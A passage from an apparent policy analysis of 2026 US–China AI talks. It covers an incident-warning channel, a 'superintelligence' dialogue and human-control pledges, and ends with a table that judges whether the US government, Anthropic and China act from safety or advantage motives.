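China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations before Xi's September visit to Washington. At the summit, the two leaders agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected a new dialogue to meet by November.

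On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he hoped the two sides would use the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These exchanges could help T even if they never led to a halt. If American and Chinese testers used the same methods, a third state could compare their results and would depend less on either government's word.

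Nine days later Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen. Besides the unwritten understanding on military decisions, Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a Chinese report that Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety, but other accounts do not confirm it. It is also unclear whether officials held a separate round of the dialogue that month. Bessent said afterwards that the chip restrictions would stay, and China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures against the new rule.

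Neither government has agreed to limit its own training, admit the other's inspectors or let a third party decide anything. An incident channel is still worth having because it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But both countries gain from it whatever their motives, so it is weak evidence of what those motives are.

### Scoring the evidence

The table applies the six tests to the American government, Anthropic and the Chinese government. "Safety" means that the evidence points more to a wish to reduce a danger to everyone than to a wish for advantage. "Advantage" means the reverse, and covers both keeping a lead and closing one. The scores are judgements, and adding them up would be a mistake. For example, the American scores for coverage and benefits come largely from the same chip controls, so they are not independent evidence.

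| Test | US government | Anthropic | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | **Advantage.** The chip controls bind China and some third states but set no limit on American training. | **Mixed.** Its proposed law would cover Anthropic and its competitors, but it wants chip controls on China as well. | **Unknown.** Its framework recognises the danger, but its effect on leading laboratories is unclear. |
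| Self-restraint | **Advantage, weakly.** Trump refuses to slow down, the accord is voluntary, and the June order was aimed at foreigners. | **Safety, moderately.** It delayed a major training run by at least six weeks and is testing a 14-day wait. | **Unknown.** No halted Chinese project is publicly known. |
| Inspection | **Advantage.** Foreign data centres must account for their customers, while no foreign inspectors visit American laboratories. | **Safety, weakly.** Six METR researchers work inside the company, but the extent of their access is disputed. | **Unknown.** Outsiders' access to its laboratories is unclear. |
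| Decision | **Advantage.** American officials write the rules, grant the licences and can add countries. | **Mixed.** It would let American authorities block its models, but gives other states no vote. | **Unknown.** It proposes an international body, but how much power other members would have is unclear. |
| Benefits | **Advantage.** The government takes a share of some chip revenue, and American companies avoid licences that local ones need. | **Advantage.** Chip controls weaken its Chinese competitors, and caution helps its reputation. | **Mixed.** Free models help third states and also undercut American companies. |
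| Expiry | **Advantage, weakly.** It has named no safety condition for ending the controls, and Trump has linked Blackwell sales to the chips becoming outdated. | **Unknown.** It has not said how large a lead would be enough to relax the controls. | **Not applicable.** It is not enforcing a halt. |
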